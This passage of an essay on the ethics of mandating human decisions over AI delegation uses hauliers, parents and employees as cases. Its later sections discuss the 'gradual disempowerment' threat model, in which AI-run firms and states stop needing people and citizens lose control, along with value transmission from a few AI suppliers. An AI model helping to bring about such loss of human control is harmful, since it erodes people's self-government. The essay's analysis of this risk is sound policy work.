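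The 30 tend to overstate what they lose. The law costs each of them $1,000 a month, because he makes $10,000 under it and would make $11,000 without it, when everybody would delegate. An owner who complains that he could be making $16,000 with AI is citing what he would make if nobody else delegated. If the law exempted the 30 and held the others to human pricing, each of the 30 would make $14,500, but $3,500 of that would depend on the others' restraint, to which he has no obvious right.

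The 30 owners still lose $1,000 a month, and they have done nothing to the 70 except compete with them. Some people would say the 70 are already coerced, because competition forces them to delegate. If competitive pressure doesn't make a choice unfree, the ban needs a further principle, roughly that a majority may impose a small cost on a minority to secure a larger benefit for itself.

Most people accept that principle for some purposes. A town that bans tall buildings to keep its skyline imposes a cost on a landowner who wanted to build one. Each of the 70 could also pay about $430 a month to compensate the 30 in full and still keep most of the $3,000 gain. A follower of Nozick would reply that paying someone for what you take from him does not mean he agreed to sell it. This disagreement is about the rights of majorities, and calculating gains and losses will not resolve it.

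The calculation can also hide people who lose far more than the average. Schelling assumed for simplicity that everyone in his model had the same payoffs, and the example gives all 30 owners the same loss. But one owner might have had a stroke and be able to run his firm only because an AI handles the quotes. He could lose the firm under the ban, and telling him that the trade as a whole was better off would be a poor answer.

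### Whether the rule is a cartel

Members of a price-fixing cartel also face a collective-action problem. Each would gain by undercutting the others, but all make more money if nobody does. If the 100 owners privately agreed not to use AI pricing, they would risk prosecution, even if they sincerely believed that people should set prices. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from bidding against one another on price. The society had argued that such competition would lead to unsafe work.

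Hauliers who ask a legislature for a ban are in a better position, because their customers have votes too, but those votes give the customers only limited protection. A customer who loses $7 on a load has little reason to write to her representative, while a haulier with $3,000 a month at stake has plenty. Hila summarises the economist Mancur Olson's general explanation, which is that the larger a group is, the more its members are tempted to leave the work to each other.

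One way to tell whether the hauliers are acting as a cartel is to check whether the ban raises their profits, as a cartel would. In the example, the ban cuts each firm's profit from $11,000 to $10,000 a month, so owners who support it are giving up money for something they care about. Suppose instead that the ban weakens competition enough for every firm to charge $10 more a load. At 260 loads a month, each firm would gain $2,600, and customers would pay an extra $260,000 in total. Even the 30 owners who don't care whether humans make the decisions would then make $12,600 a month, which is more than they make when everyone uses AI. All 100 owners would vote for the ban, so the vote wouldn't show who they think should set prices.

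The same suspicion applies to Mill's workers. If they earned ten hours' wages for nine hours' work, their employers would pay about 11% more for each hour. Many people don't mind this, because they think factory workers have less than their employers and bargain from a weaker position. Hauliers can't assume the same sympathy, because their customers may include a farmer who earns less than they do.

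### Parents who buy AI and would ban it

The example assumes that 70 owners want a rule none of them would follow alone. There is some evidence that parents are in this position. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*, asked parents of teenagers what they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child's schoolwork. The two main experiments had 1,992 participants. Each parent named a price for each of four situations, in which 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of other teenagers in their area used AI.

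Parents had a reason to answer honestly. One in a hundred would get the subscription if the price they had named was higher than a randomly drawn sum of money, and would get the money otherwise. A parent who exaggerated might end up with the subscription when she would rather have had the cash.

In the first experiment, with 993 American parents, the average price they offered for AI rose by $1.83 for every ten percentage points of use by other teenagers. It was over 60% higher when 80% of other teenagers used AI than when 20% did. As a warning, the researchers also told about half of the parents the exam results from the study by Bastani and colleagues. These parents became much more pessimistic about what AI does to young people's skills, but they offered almost exactly as much for it as the others. However, 57% of them said they would prefer that no student was allowed to use AI, compared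 with 44% of the other parents.

Follow-up experiments count against the explanation that parents offered more simply because they took other families' use as a sign that AI was good. Telling parents that more teenagers used AI neither raised their ratings of it nor made them less willing to ban it.

Warnings did reduce demand in some other versions of the study. In the second main experiment, where the researchers didn't mention AI's short-term benefits, the same warning lowered the average price by $4.22, or almost a fifth (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025, *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, working paper). A later experiment with a stronger warning also reduced demand. In both, parents still offered more when more teenagers used AI. Informing people may therefore achieve part of what supporters of a ban want the law to achieve.

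It is also unclear whether most parents want a ban. Without the warning, only 44% supported one. Parents could only answer yes or no to a world in which no student could use AI. *AI for homework* (2026), a press release from a research cluster to which one of the researchers belongs, ECONtribute, nevertheless describes their answers as support for "school-wide rules or bans". In a smaller experiment, 56% of parents supported banning AI that solves mathematics problems for students, but only 39% supported banning a structured AI tutor.

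In the first experiment, the researchers asked 458 parents why they let their children use AI although they would prefer a ban. The most common answer, given by 92 parents (about a fifth), was pressure to keep up with others, and the researchers think this figure understates the pressure. Others said that they limited their child's use, that the child used AI only outside schoolwork, or that they had no control over it. Those parents differ from the haulier who delegates only because his rivals do.

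### Why schools are a poor guide to firms

The collective-action reply is unusually strong for schoolwork. Much of the benefit of a higher grade is that it moves a student ahead of others in the queue for university. The work is also meant to teach her something, so having an AI do it defeats the purpose. By contrast, a customer who wants timber moved does not mind whether the manager learned anything from pricing the load, and the time the AI saves is a real gain.

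Parents are also choosing for their children rather than for themselves. Society already makes children attend school and decides much of what they do there, and few defenders of liberty think this wrongs the children. A rule against using AI for homework would extend that control a little, while telling an adult how to run her own business would be a much bigger step.

In one respect firms may feel the pressure more than parents do, because a haulier that falls far enough behind closes, while a student who falls behind usually stays in school. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that the same fear of falling behind leads firms to invest in AI that may not pay off, though they ran no experiments with firms. Their results are a reason to ask hauliers what rule they would want, but don't show what hauliers would answer.

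### Students who would pay to lose TikTok

Some of the same researchers had earlier studied young adults. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. TikTok users wanted $55 on average to give up the app for four weeks while their fellow students kept it. They would pay $24 on average to have everyone on campus, themselves included, give it up. For Instagram the figures were $47 and $6. Many of those who wished the apps gone said they kept using them for fear of missing out.

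These students resemble the hauliers more than the parents do, because they were choosing for themselves and had money at stake on both questions. Only 46% of Instagram users would have paid anything to rid their campus of it, but the average was against the app because those who disliked it felt more strongly than those who liked it. A campus ban would therefore have raised the users' total welfare without most of them supporting it, like the haulage ban with 26 supporters.

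The TikTok results depend on the question asked. About 60% of its users put a negative value on having it on campus, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. Some students may have wanted a four-week break from TikTok with their friends, but not the end of TikTok.

Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that it would make sense for governments to ban social media for adults, since many people benefit from the apps and older adults may use them for different reasons. They prefer rules against features that make life worse for people who stay away, and perhaps warning labels or moderate taxes. Some of them have founded a company that helps groups take time off social media together, so they have a commercial interest in voluntary solutions.

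### What people would charge to give up AI

Other evidence suggests that some people would lose a great deal if AI were taken away from them. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked representative samples of American adults how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. The average was $98 in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026. The median was much lower, rising from $3.40 to $11.40. From the averages, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that AI was worth $172 billion a year to American users, far more than the companies earned from it. An update from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that individual valuations fell slightly between March and July 2026.

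The gap between the average and the median means that most people would lose little from a ban, while a minority would lose hundreds of dollars a month. A human-involvement mandate would take away less than the survey measures, because people could still ask a chatbot for advice and then decide for themselves. But the heaviest users may also be the people who delegate most.

The survey asked people to give up their own access while everyone else kept theirs. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) shows why this can mislead. The usual measure of a product's value to consumers takes other people's use as given, so it leaves out any harm the product does to non-users. By that measure TikTok and Instagram made students better off, but both made them worse off on average once the researchers counted the harm to non-users.

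A freelance translator might want $500 to go without AI for a month mainly because her competitors would still have it. If they all had to give it up, she might ask for $50, or even pay for the rule. Workplace use was one of the strongest predictors of a high valuation, which could be because competition matters or because AI is more useful at work. The students' experiment included a maps app for comparison, and only 5% of the students wanted a world without it, presumably because a map is useful however many other people have one. To find out whether AI is more like TikTok or a maps app, researchers would have to ask people like the translator what they would want if everyone in their trade gave up AI together.

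## Whether a choice made under competitive pressure is voluntary

A haulier who lets an AI set his prices because rivals with AI are taking his customers may feel that he never chose to. Supporters of a mandate can agree, because once enough rivals delegate, someone who would rather decide for himself has no acceptable alternative. On this view, it is misleading to call his delegation voluntary, and a law against it does not override a free choice. Unlike the collective-action reply, this anti-coercion reply does not depend on how many hauliers want a ban, since even one unwilling owner among a hundred could complain that he had no real choice.

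### Threats, bad alternatives and costs

A robber who points a gun at a bank manager and tells her to open the safe threatens to make her worse off if she refuses. Nobody threatens Daisy, a character invented by the political philosopher Serena Olsaretti and described in *The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn 2008). Daisy lives in a city in the middle of a desert and stays only because she would die trying to cross it. Olsaretti thinks Daisy is free to leave but does not stay voluntarily. Wendy lives in a city surrounded by an impenetrable fence, so she is not free to leave, but she stays voluntarily because she is happy there and the fence is not why she stays.

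The retiree, by contrast, could still live comfortably without delegating. On the figures used earlier, managing her own savings would cost her $3,400 a year.

Some threats are trivial, such as a boss's threat to cancel a $50 bonus. The haulage owner's rivals don't threaten him, but they could leave him with far worse options than that threat would. The anti-coercion reply therefore applies to him only if a lack of acceptable alternatives can make a choice involuntary without a threat.

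### Nozick, Cohen and Hale

Nozick thought that competitive pressure could not make a choice involuntary unless other people had removed the alternatives by doing something they had no right to do. He imagined 26 men and 26 women who all want to marry and who rank one another in the same order. The most attractive pair marry, then the next, until the last man and woman can choose only between each other and nobody. Nozick held that they marry voluntarily, because the other fifty people acted within their rights. By the same reasoning, a haulage owner who delegates to AI does so voluntarily even if the alternative is bankruptcy, because his rivals had a right to buy AI and his customers had a right to leave him.

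G. A. Cohen objected that, on Nozick's account, a justly convicted burglar is not forced to stay in prison. Using the account to defend the liberty objection is also circular. If the owner's choice is voluntary only because his rivals have a right to delegate, its voluntariness cannot show that they have that right, which is what the dispute over the mandate is about. Olsaretti argues in *Freedom, Force and Choice* (1998) that a moralised definition of voluntariness like Nozick's underlies libertarian defences of the unregulated market, and that Nozick's version contains fatal mistakes.

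Cohen thought people could be forced by a situation nobody had set out to create. In *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* he grants that everyone is legally entitled to work for no one, but points out that most people cannot afford to. A long history of market transactions has left them having to work for somebody. A few years of lawful software purchases could similarly leave hauliers unable to make a living by pricing loads themselves.

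Cohen also distinguished between what each person can do and what everyone can do. In his example, ten people are locked in a room with a key that will let only one of them out. Any of them may use it, so each is free to leave as long as nobody else has, but they are not all free to leave. Suppose enough customers will pay extra for a quote from a human to support three haulage firms out of a hundred. A defender of liberty can truthfully tell any one owner that he could have gone after those customers, but cannot truthfully say the same to seventy owners together.

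The American lawyer and economist Robert Hale went much further than Cohen. In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, Hale (1923) considered a man with no property who refuses to work for anyone. The man has to eat, but the law forbids him to take other people's food, grow his own on their land, or make goods with their machines. He will starve unless he works for an owner, so Hale concluded that property law coerces him into wage work. In his view, the worker also coerces his employer by threatening to leave, and customers do so by threatening to keep their money. By his reasoning, even a man who pays five cents for a bag of peanuts is paying to be released from a legal duty not to take them.

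Hale's argument is a good answer to the view that a mandate is coercion while the market is simply freedom. But it does not favour the mandate, because he used "coercion" without moral judgement, writing that "to call an act coercive is not by any means to condemn it". He thought people often reasoned in a circle when they disliked some kind of pressure, discovered that it was coercive, and then condemned it for that reason.

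The philosopher Matt Zwolinski, introducing his 2026 paper *Are Markets Coercive?*, objects that Hale's reasoning would also make a person who keeps both kidneys guilty of coercing a patient who needs one. If coercion is everywhere, the word cannot distinguish the arrangements that deserve criticism from the rest. Zwolinski agrees with Hale that markets are coercive but thinks that how much this matters morally varies. It matters more in a company town and much less in a competitive market with a decent safety net, where people have alternatives, their vital interests are safe and nobody has much power over them.

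This is plausible about most market pressure, but here competition itself pushes the haulage owner to delegate. A haulier with a local monopoly could price loads by hand for decades, whereas one with 99 competitors may have to stop within a year or two. Competition does improve his position in another way, because if he closes his firm, the 99 others might employ him.

### Olsaretti's test

Olsaretti's own account lies between Nozick's and Hale's. She holds that a choice is non-voluntary if the person makes it because they believe the alternatives are unacceptable. Bornschein (2022), in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, explains that the standard of acceptability is objective and concerns well-being. An option that left someone without food, water or shelter would fail it. The standard is objective, so a man is not forced to drink champagne just because he thinks nothing else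 is fit to drink.

A person's beliefs about her options still affect whether her choice is voluntary. Colburn imagines Hilda, a bank manager who opens the safe because she thinks the robber's gun is loaded. The gun is empty, but she still acts non-voluntarily. A haulier also acts non-voluntarily if he buys an AI system because a salesman has convinced him that firms without one go bankrupt within a year, even if this is false. However, he needs better information, and a ban on AI pricing would be a poor way to provide it.

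Whether a choice is voluntary also depends on the reason for it. An owner who would have bought the system anyway, because he hates pricing loads, delegates voluntarily even if he would have lost his house if he hadn't. The anti-coercion reply therefore doesn't apply to people who want to delegate, however fierce the competition.

Colburn adds that an option must be unacceptable on its own merits, not just much worse than the alternative. In the previous section's example, an owner who keeps pricing by hand when 30% of firms delegate makes $7,300 a month, while the delegating firms make $14,500. He can live on $7,300, so if he switches, he does so voluntarily. Once everyone else has delegated, he makes $1,000 a month by hand, and the reply becomes much more persuasive.

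The haulier may see this coming and switch early. Colburn's discussion of an alcoholic suggests that even then he acts voluntarily. Colburn thinks giving up drink to avoid an early death is usually voluntary, because one more drink probably won't kill the drinker. Likewise, one more month of hand pricing probably won't ruin the haulier. But this test seems too strict, because the haulier's options get worse while he waits. By the time one more month would ruin him, he may be unable to afford the AI.

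### The haulage owner and the claims handler

Even the last owner who sets prices by hand has an alternative to delegating. Suppose he could sell his lorries for $600,000 and run another firm's depot for $70,000 a year. He might be heartbroken to lose the firm his father built, but his alternative would be far better than Daisy's in the desert. If he is 61, owes more than the lorries are worth and has put up his house as security, he may not have an acceptable alternative either. Whether the market has forced him to delegate therefore depends on his debts and age as well as on his rivals' software.

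Some people will think this sets the standard for being forced too high. Annegarn's *Parental Responsibility, Autonomy and Genetic Enhancement* quotes Peter Kramer, who says that athletes whose rivals take steroids remain free to refuse, but only by giving up goals they have worked towards for years. Thomas Murray called this "free choice under pressure". The athlete would not starve if she quit, but most people still think her sport should protect her from the choice. However, steroids also damage her health, and a ban leaves the competition much as it was, so one can support it without believing that anybody forced her. AI pricing, unlike steroids, saves work, so the comparison is less helpful to hauliers.

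A claims handler at an insurance company has a clearer complaint if her manager threatens to dismiss her unless she lets an AI settle the claims assigned to her without reviewing them herself. If she has no savings and few prospects of another job, her compliance is non-voluntary on Olsaretti's account. Nozick would call it voluntary as long as her contract allows the company to dismiss her.

The liberty objection hardly applied to her anyway, since the decisions about claims belonged to the company and she made them as its employee. A law that stops the manager from giving the order overrides the company's choice to delegate, not hers. The company can object that the law restricts its freedom of contract, but it cannot also claim that she freely agreed.

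### The job applicant and the retiree

Suppose nine of the ten large employers in a town accept applications only through AI agents, which answer questions and negotiate hours and pay before any human is involved. A warehouse worker who would rather speak for himself can refuse to use an agent, but he can then apply to only one large employer. No employer has threatened him. Each of the nine has offered him a chance of a job if he uses an agent, and he could ignore that offer if only one employer set this condition. When nine set it and he needs the wages, he may have no acceptable alternative.

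Whether the employers wrong him is a further question. Bornschein quotes Olsaretti's discussion of a traveller lost in the desert who meets someone who knows the way out. If the guide lets him follow her, he has no real choice but to accept, and she has done nothing wrong. If she demands that he first agree to work for her for ten years at subsistence wages, Olsaretti thinks she has committed an injustice, because she set the terms that force him. An employer that insists on an AI agent when a paper form would do as well resembles the second guide, though its terms are far milder. An employer that gets 40,000 applications a month has a better excuse for insisting. Bornschein doubts that even the second guide contributes to forcing the traveller, since she didn't get him lost.

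These arguments do not justify restricting the retiree. Nobody has threatened her, she has a comfortable alternative, and she delegates because she dislikes managing money. Hale could find coercion in the fee she pays, as he did in the price of peanuts, but that would not distinguish paying for AI from buying groceries. The arguments also do not justify restricting the man who gave up his veto or the hauliers who are glad to hand over their pricing, so a mandate that covers these people needs some other justification.

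### Options that harm people who refuse them

The retiree's neighbour, who picks her own funds, might still wish that AI managers did not exist. John Rawls wrote in *A Theory of Justice* that nobody is compelled to accept a larger share of liberty, "nor does a person suffer from greater liberty". Gerald Dworkin disagreed in his article "Is More Choice Better Than Less?". According to Green's (2012) summary in *Dworkin on choice*, Dworkin replied that a person can object to a new liberty even if she never uses it, because everyone gets it.

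Annegarn's thesis on genetic enhancement sets out several of the drawbacks of having a choice that Dworkin had in mind. Making a decision takes time and causes worry. Once people have a choice, others hold them responsible for it and press them to conform. A new option can also change an old one. If the law allows work on the Sabbath, people can still rest that day, but they can no longer be sure that everyone else is resting too. Similarly, if AI pricing is legal, a haulier can still set prices by hand, but he can't be sure that his rivals do.

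For a doctor who declines to use AI, the main pressure is being held responsible for what she misses. Before the AI existed, a patient whose faint tumour she missed on a scan would have been considered unlucky. Now the patient can ask why she didn't run the scan through the system. Dworkin described this effect of knowing that he has a choice: "my failure to choose now counts against me". The doctor may start using the AI because she is tired of defending herself, even if she does not think it improves her work.

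The American philosopher David Velleman developed this idea in *Against the Right to Die*, first published in 1992. He argues that the option of euthanasia could harm patients even if they never chose it by mistake. Someone invited to dinner can accept or decline, but he can no longer stay at home without having declined. Likewise, a patient with a right to die can no longer stay alive without having chosen to, so his family, who may be paying for his care, can expect him to justify that choice. If he fears that they will think him unreasonable and withdraw from him, he may be right to choose death, although he would have been best off without the option. Velleman compares this to duelling, where men fought because declining a challenge was a disgrace, and a law that removed the option would also have removed the reason to fight.

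A manager who hires drivers could similarly lose the ability to hire by interview without explaining why. No one asks her for a reason while everybody does it, but once her competitors use AI, a rejected driver or the firm's bank might. She may then switch to AI because she does not want to be the manager who refused. Supporters of a mandate can sympathise with her without being paternalistic, since on Velleman's argument being given the option harms her even if she uses it perfectly.

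But Velleman's argument applies only to someone who owes no explanation and would suffer badly for failing to give one, and few people who refuse to delegate fit that description. A patient owes nobody a justification for being alive, but a doctor owes her patients one for how she diagnoses them. If the AI would catch three tumours in every hundred that she misses, they are right to ask. *‘Alive by default’* (2019), a critical discussion of Velleman, describes Velleman's patients as having to justify themselves to their "epistemic peers", roughly people as well placed to judge as they are. A doctor's epistemic peers are her colleagues, and answering to them is part of the job. The retiree's neighbour owes no one an explanation, but she only has to put up with her son asking at lunch why she still reads fund reports.

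Velleman also accepts that some harmful options must remain. Patients may refuse treatment because they have a right not to be drugged or operated on against their will, even though this option also lets some of them end their lives and exposes them to pressure. If people have a right to delegate their own affairs, the discomfort of those who refuse to delegate does not justify taking it away. The fact that some options are harmful also does not mean that people would generally be better off with fewer. *Do We Have Too Much Choice?* argues that further increases in choice are possible and desirable.

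### Protecting people who refuse

A defender of liberty can accept that some people delegate under duress and still oppose a ban. If the wrong is that they had to delegate, the law should protect their right to refuse and leave willing delegators alone. It could forbid employers to punish staff who won't hand decisions to AI, require employers to accept applications submitted without an AI agent, and provide income support for people who lose their living by refusing. This rejoinder is strong because it addresses every complaint in the anti-coercion reply without restricting the retiree.

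A right to refuse to use AI could work well for the claims handler. Suppose she is one of 40 handlers who each settle ten claims a day at $30 a claim, and the AI can settle them for $1 each. If she and one colleague refuse to use it, the company spends $980 a day on its 400 claims instead of $400, a difference a large insurer could easily afford. The right would have to cover hiring and promotion as well as dismissal, or the company would ask applicants about AI and reject those who would refuse to use it. The federal Right to Override Act would give health professionals narrower protection for overriding an AI's output.

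If all 40 refuse, the company spends $12,000 a day on work that a rival does for $400. It will probably abolish the job of claims handler, and a right not to be dismissed for refusing doesn't protect someone whose job no longer exists. So the right protects staff only when few of them use it, or when their employer faces little competition, as a public hospital might. Extending it to every insurer would help only if staff at the rival companies refused in similar numbers.

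A rule that employers must accept a paper form helps the warehouse worker if employers demanded agents for their own convenience. It helps less if the pressure comes from other applicants, because when their agents each send out 500 applications, an employer may accept his form but never get round to reading it.

A legal right to refuse also can't restore the position people were in before anyone asked them to delegate. Velleman points out that asking someone whether he would like a dinner invitation is usually as awkward as inviting him. The claims handler who invokes her right has put her refusal on record, and her colleagues may resent doing the work that she won't give to the AI. This is a reason to keep refusals confidential where possible, but hardly a reason to stop 38 willing colleagues from using the AI.

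### When the pressure comes from the market

The haulage owner already has a legal right to price his own loads. He needs customers, and the law can't guarantee him any without forcing somebody to hire him.

Courts could at least release him from his contract with the AI provider. Bornschein argues that libertarians who accepted Olsaretti's account would have to treat contracts as unenforceable when one side signed for lack of an acceptable alternative, but could still oppose regulation and redistribution, because those are coercive too. He thinks this would make it much harder for the very poor to escape poverty, and he cites research attributing the high interest rates that poor borrowers pay in developing countries to weak contract enforcement. Struggling hauliers might have similar trouble, because a provider that could not enforce its contracts would probably charge them more or require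 payment in advance. An owner released from his contract would also return to a trade in which he makes $1,000 a month.

Income support would help him more, though a strict libertarian could not offer it because it depends on taxation. Suppose the state guarantees every owner $5,000 a month, enough to live on decently. The last owner to price by hand now has an acceptable alternative to delegating, so on Olsaretti's account he is no longer forced to delegate. But he will probably do so anyway. If making the decisions himself is worth $4,000 a month to him, refusing is worth $9,000 including the guarantee, while delegating pays $11,000. The state would have to guarantee him more than $7,000 a month to change his mind.

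The support would have made his choice voluntary without keeping any human in charge of prices. That would satisfy someone who objected only to coercion. Someone who wanted people to go on making these decisions would still want a mandate, and would have to argue either that most hauliers prefer one or that something is wrong with a trade in which no human decides, even if every owner freely agreed to it. The philosopher Waheed Hussain made the second kind of argument about markets in general. According to Franklin-Hall's *Freedom and the Invisible Hand* (2025), Hussain valued markets for their efficiency but thought them potentially "authoritarian", because they draw people into patterns of activity that bypass their own judgement.

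## Self-government as a reason to keep decisions human

AI could end up running the haulage trade without anyone having decided that it should. A legislature could decide whether it should, and there are two different arguments that it may keep some decisions human against the wishes of people who would freely delegate them. One is that a democratic majority has authority over economic life. The other is that if enough people and firms delegate, citizens will lose control of their government, which would harm everyone, including those who never delegated anything.

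### The authority of a majority

In *Social-Republican Property*, Simon defines economic democracy as the idea that norms of equality and participation, which classical liberals apply only to government, should also apply to economic life. On this view, how hauliers price loads is a public question, like where to build a road. If the 30 owners who would rather use AI lose the vote, they have no more grounds for complaint than people who voted against the road.

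Hale's point that property law already shapes the market supports this view. But Holmes's dissent in *Lochner* left open whether a law a majority may pass is also just. A majority's authority also gives no reason to prefer human decisions. The same voters could require every haulier to use AI because it is quicker, and a manager who loved pricing loads by hand would have to accept that too.

The argument is least attractive when the majority's reason is an ideal of how to live. Suppose 60% of voters think that a self-respecting person manages her own money, and they pass a law that makes the retiree do so. They are imposing their idea of a good life on her, which is paternalistic however many of them there are. A defender of majority rule could reply that voters may set the terms on which people deal with one another but not how each person runs her household. That limit is sensible, but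 under it voters could not make the retiree manage her own money.

### When governments stop needing people

The argument from lost self-government begins with the question of why states and markets have served ordinary people as well as they have. Voting and consumer choice are part of the answer, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests that these institutions' need for people may matter even more. States needed workers to tax, clerks to run their offices and soldiers who would obey. This gave them reasons to educate their citizens, extend political rights and avoid treating people so badly that they stopped cooperating. Firms needed workers and customers. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, and most customers have money to spend because they work.

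Kulveit and colleagues think AI could remove these reasons one at a time. Firms that let AI decide outcompete firms that keep close human oversight, so firms employ fewer people. As wages shrink, governments collect more of their taxes from AI profits, and a government that depends on those taxes loses little by neglecting schools or ignoring voters. If AI also replaces police and soldiers, the government no longer has to worry that they will refuse an order. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the money lobbying against rules that would stop them. Elections might continue, but their results would matter less and less.

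This can happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI involved does exactly what its user wants. The problem is a serious challenge to the liberty objection because making AI more obedient would not solve it.

The main historical comparison is with rentier states, which are funded by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a "token tax" on AI, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most people in such states live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich. Kulveit and colleagues argue more carefully that a government with oil money can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and that people who pay no taxes take less part in politics.

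Political scientists disagree about how much oil harms democracy. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil exporters tended to be less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over many decades, reported in 2011 that oil had not generally made them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. But an oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, and a state with capable AI might not, so the comparison with oil could understate the danger.

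### What a mandate would preserve

Kulveit and colleagues propose laws requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and limits on AI's autonomy in some fields and on its ownership of assets. They expect such measures to serve "mostly as stopgaps". The more value a rule sacrifices, the more people gain by getting round it, and countries that adopt it may fall behind those that don't. On the figures used earlier, a haulage firm whose manager signs the AI's quotes without reading them saves nearly $24 a load, or about $6,000 a month at 260 loads.

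A mandate can also preserve human decisions without preserving the government's need for people. If a manager takes an hour to price a load, pricing 60 loads a week takes one and a half full-time jobs, and the government taxes the wages. If she instead approves each of the AI's quotes in ten seconds, the work takes ten minutes a week. A human still approves every price, but the government would lose almost no tax revenue if she stopped working. A mandate would have to require substantial human work to do much to preserve the government's reliance on taxes from wages.

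Asking the state to correct the economy also carries a danger, which Kulveit and colleagues illustrate with redistribution. If people live on payments that the government funds from AI profits, the government gains economic power over them as they lose their economic power over the government. This counts against the income guarantee discussed in the previous section. With $5,000 a month, the last haulier to price by hand would no longer depend on the market, but he would depend on whoever sets the payment.

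A mandate is better in this respect because he could go on earning his living. But it would give officials more power, especially if they could grant exemptions. If one firm were exempt from a ban that bound the other 99, it would make almost $16,000 a month instead of $10,000, and its owner would have good reason to stay friendly with the minister.

Some delegation might strengthen self-government. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to develop AI delegates that can represent people's interests faithfully and stay competitive. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) says that rich organisations could use swarms of agents to overwhelm public consultations, but that ordinary citizens could also use agents to draft policy proposals and run campaigns. A tenants' group that can't afford a planning lawyer might have an AI read a developer's 900-page application and file an objection, and a law that made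 the tenants read it all themselves would mostly help the developer.

### The evidence in 2026

Nobody appears to have shown that private delegation has cost citizens any political influence. Kulveit and colleagues base their case on incentives and historical comparison, and they list ways of measuring disempowerment that researchers still need to develop.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates institutions that focus on dramatic crises, neglect slower problems and bypass human judgement because it is slow, until people no longer have the skills to take control back. This happens within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if the institutions adopt safeguards such as procedures for contesting decisions. These results follow from Sahoo's equations, which may not describe any real government. Sahoo's remedy is also narrower than a general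 mandate. He wants people to deliberate over high-impact questions of government, because he thinks a society loses the ability to deliberate if it never practises.

*The Division of Understanding* (2026) examines how people's work affects what they understand about public policy and therefore how well they can hold politicians to account. It combines a theoretical model with descriptive evidence about occupations. In the model, the effect of AI depends on whether it takes over the narrow tasks of specialists or the work of coordinators, who combine different kinds of knowledge. A haulage manager who has to think about fuel duty, wages and road closures every day probably learns something useful to a voter. If an AI takes over her pricing, she may no longer learn it, whereas an AI that only checked her invoices might give her more time to think about these issues. The direction of the effect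 may therefore differ from job to job.

The evidence that AI can change political opinions is firmer. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites work by Bai and colleagues in which conversations with AI changed voters' preferences on contested issues. It also warns that people who let AI form their opinions may become worse at reasoning for themselves. This is a good reason to be careful about AI in politics, but an owner who lets an AI price timber is not delegating a political judgment.

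The lack of evidence is less reassuring than it would be for an ordinary policy, since Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss could be effectively irreversible. Citizens who waited for proof might no longer have the influence to act on it. Still, a government can look for early signs without restricting anybody. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures such as the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and the complexity of new laws as a guide to whether people can still understand them.

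### A few suppliers and millions of users

If a handful of companies supply everyone's AI, those companies may influence many decisions that look independent. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno call one form of this "implicit value transmission". Models carry values from their training and their developers' choices, and researchers have repeatedly found political and cultural leanings in widely used models. People who take a model's answers as neutral may adopt its values without noticing.

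Perfect obedience would not remove this influence, because users rarely spell out everything they want. Suppose the retiree tells her AI to avoid harmful companies. The AI still has to decide whether a nuclear power firm or an arms manufacturer is harmful. If ten million customers with $100,000 each have given the same instruction, and an update changes how the model classifies arms manufacturers, the supplier has changed how $1 trillion is invested without any customer asking for it.

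A few large fund companies already have this kind of concentrated influence, because they cast the shareholder votes attached to millions of people's savings. Some have begun to let investors choose how to cast those votes. A rule could similarly require AI suppliers to announce such changes and ask customers what they mean by "harmful". That would address the problem better than making the retiree approve 200 trades a year, since the same model would have drawn up the list she was approving.

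### Freedom as non-domination

The liberty objection treats a mandate as a loss of freedom because it interferes with what people want to do. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which is unrelated to the American party, define freedom differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* uses the standard example of a slave whose master is kind and mostly leaves him alone. If freedom means the absence of interference, this slave is fairly free, and he becomes freer as he learns to keep his master in a good mood. Republicans think this is absurd, because the master could start whipping him tomorrow.

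The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination. A person is free to the extent that nobody has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". On one common republican view, power is arbitrary when the people it affects do not control it. A law does not make citizens less free in this sense if they share control of the state that passes it, and it makes them freer if it reduces someone else's arbitrary power over them.

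This could make a mandate a condition of liberty rather than a restriction on it. In its sixth year with an AI, the haulage firm would have to spend $250,000 to go back to human pricing. Its provider may have behaved impeccably so far, but it could raise its fee by $3,000 a month and the owners would probably pay. They depend on the provider's goodwill, much as a slave depends on his master's, though they have far less at stake. If the law had always required the firm to have people price some loads, the owners could now threaten to leave the provider. They might sensibly have voted for such a law to protect their freedom.

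Competition might protect them more cheaply. *Market Freedom as Antipower* argues that competition restrains market power and, at the limit, eliminates it. If the law made providers hand over a customer's price history in a form rivals could use, the firm might be able to switch providers for $5,000, and its owners would never have to price another load. No single provider could exploit them, though they would still depend on AI providers as a group.

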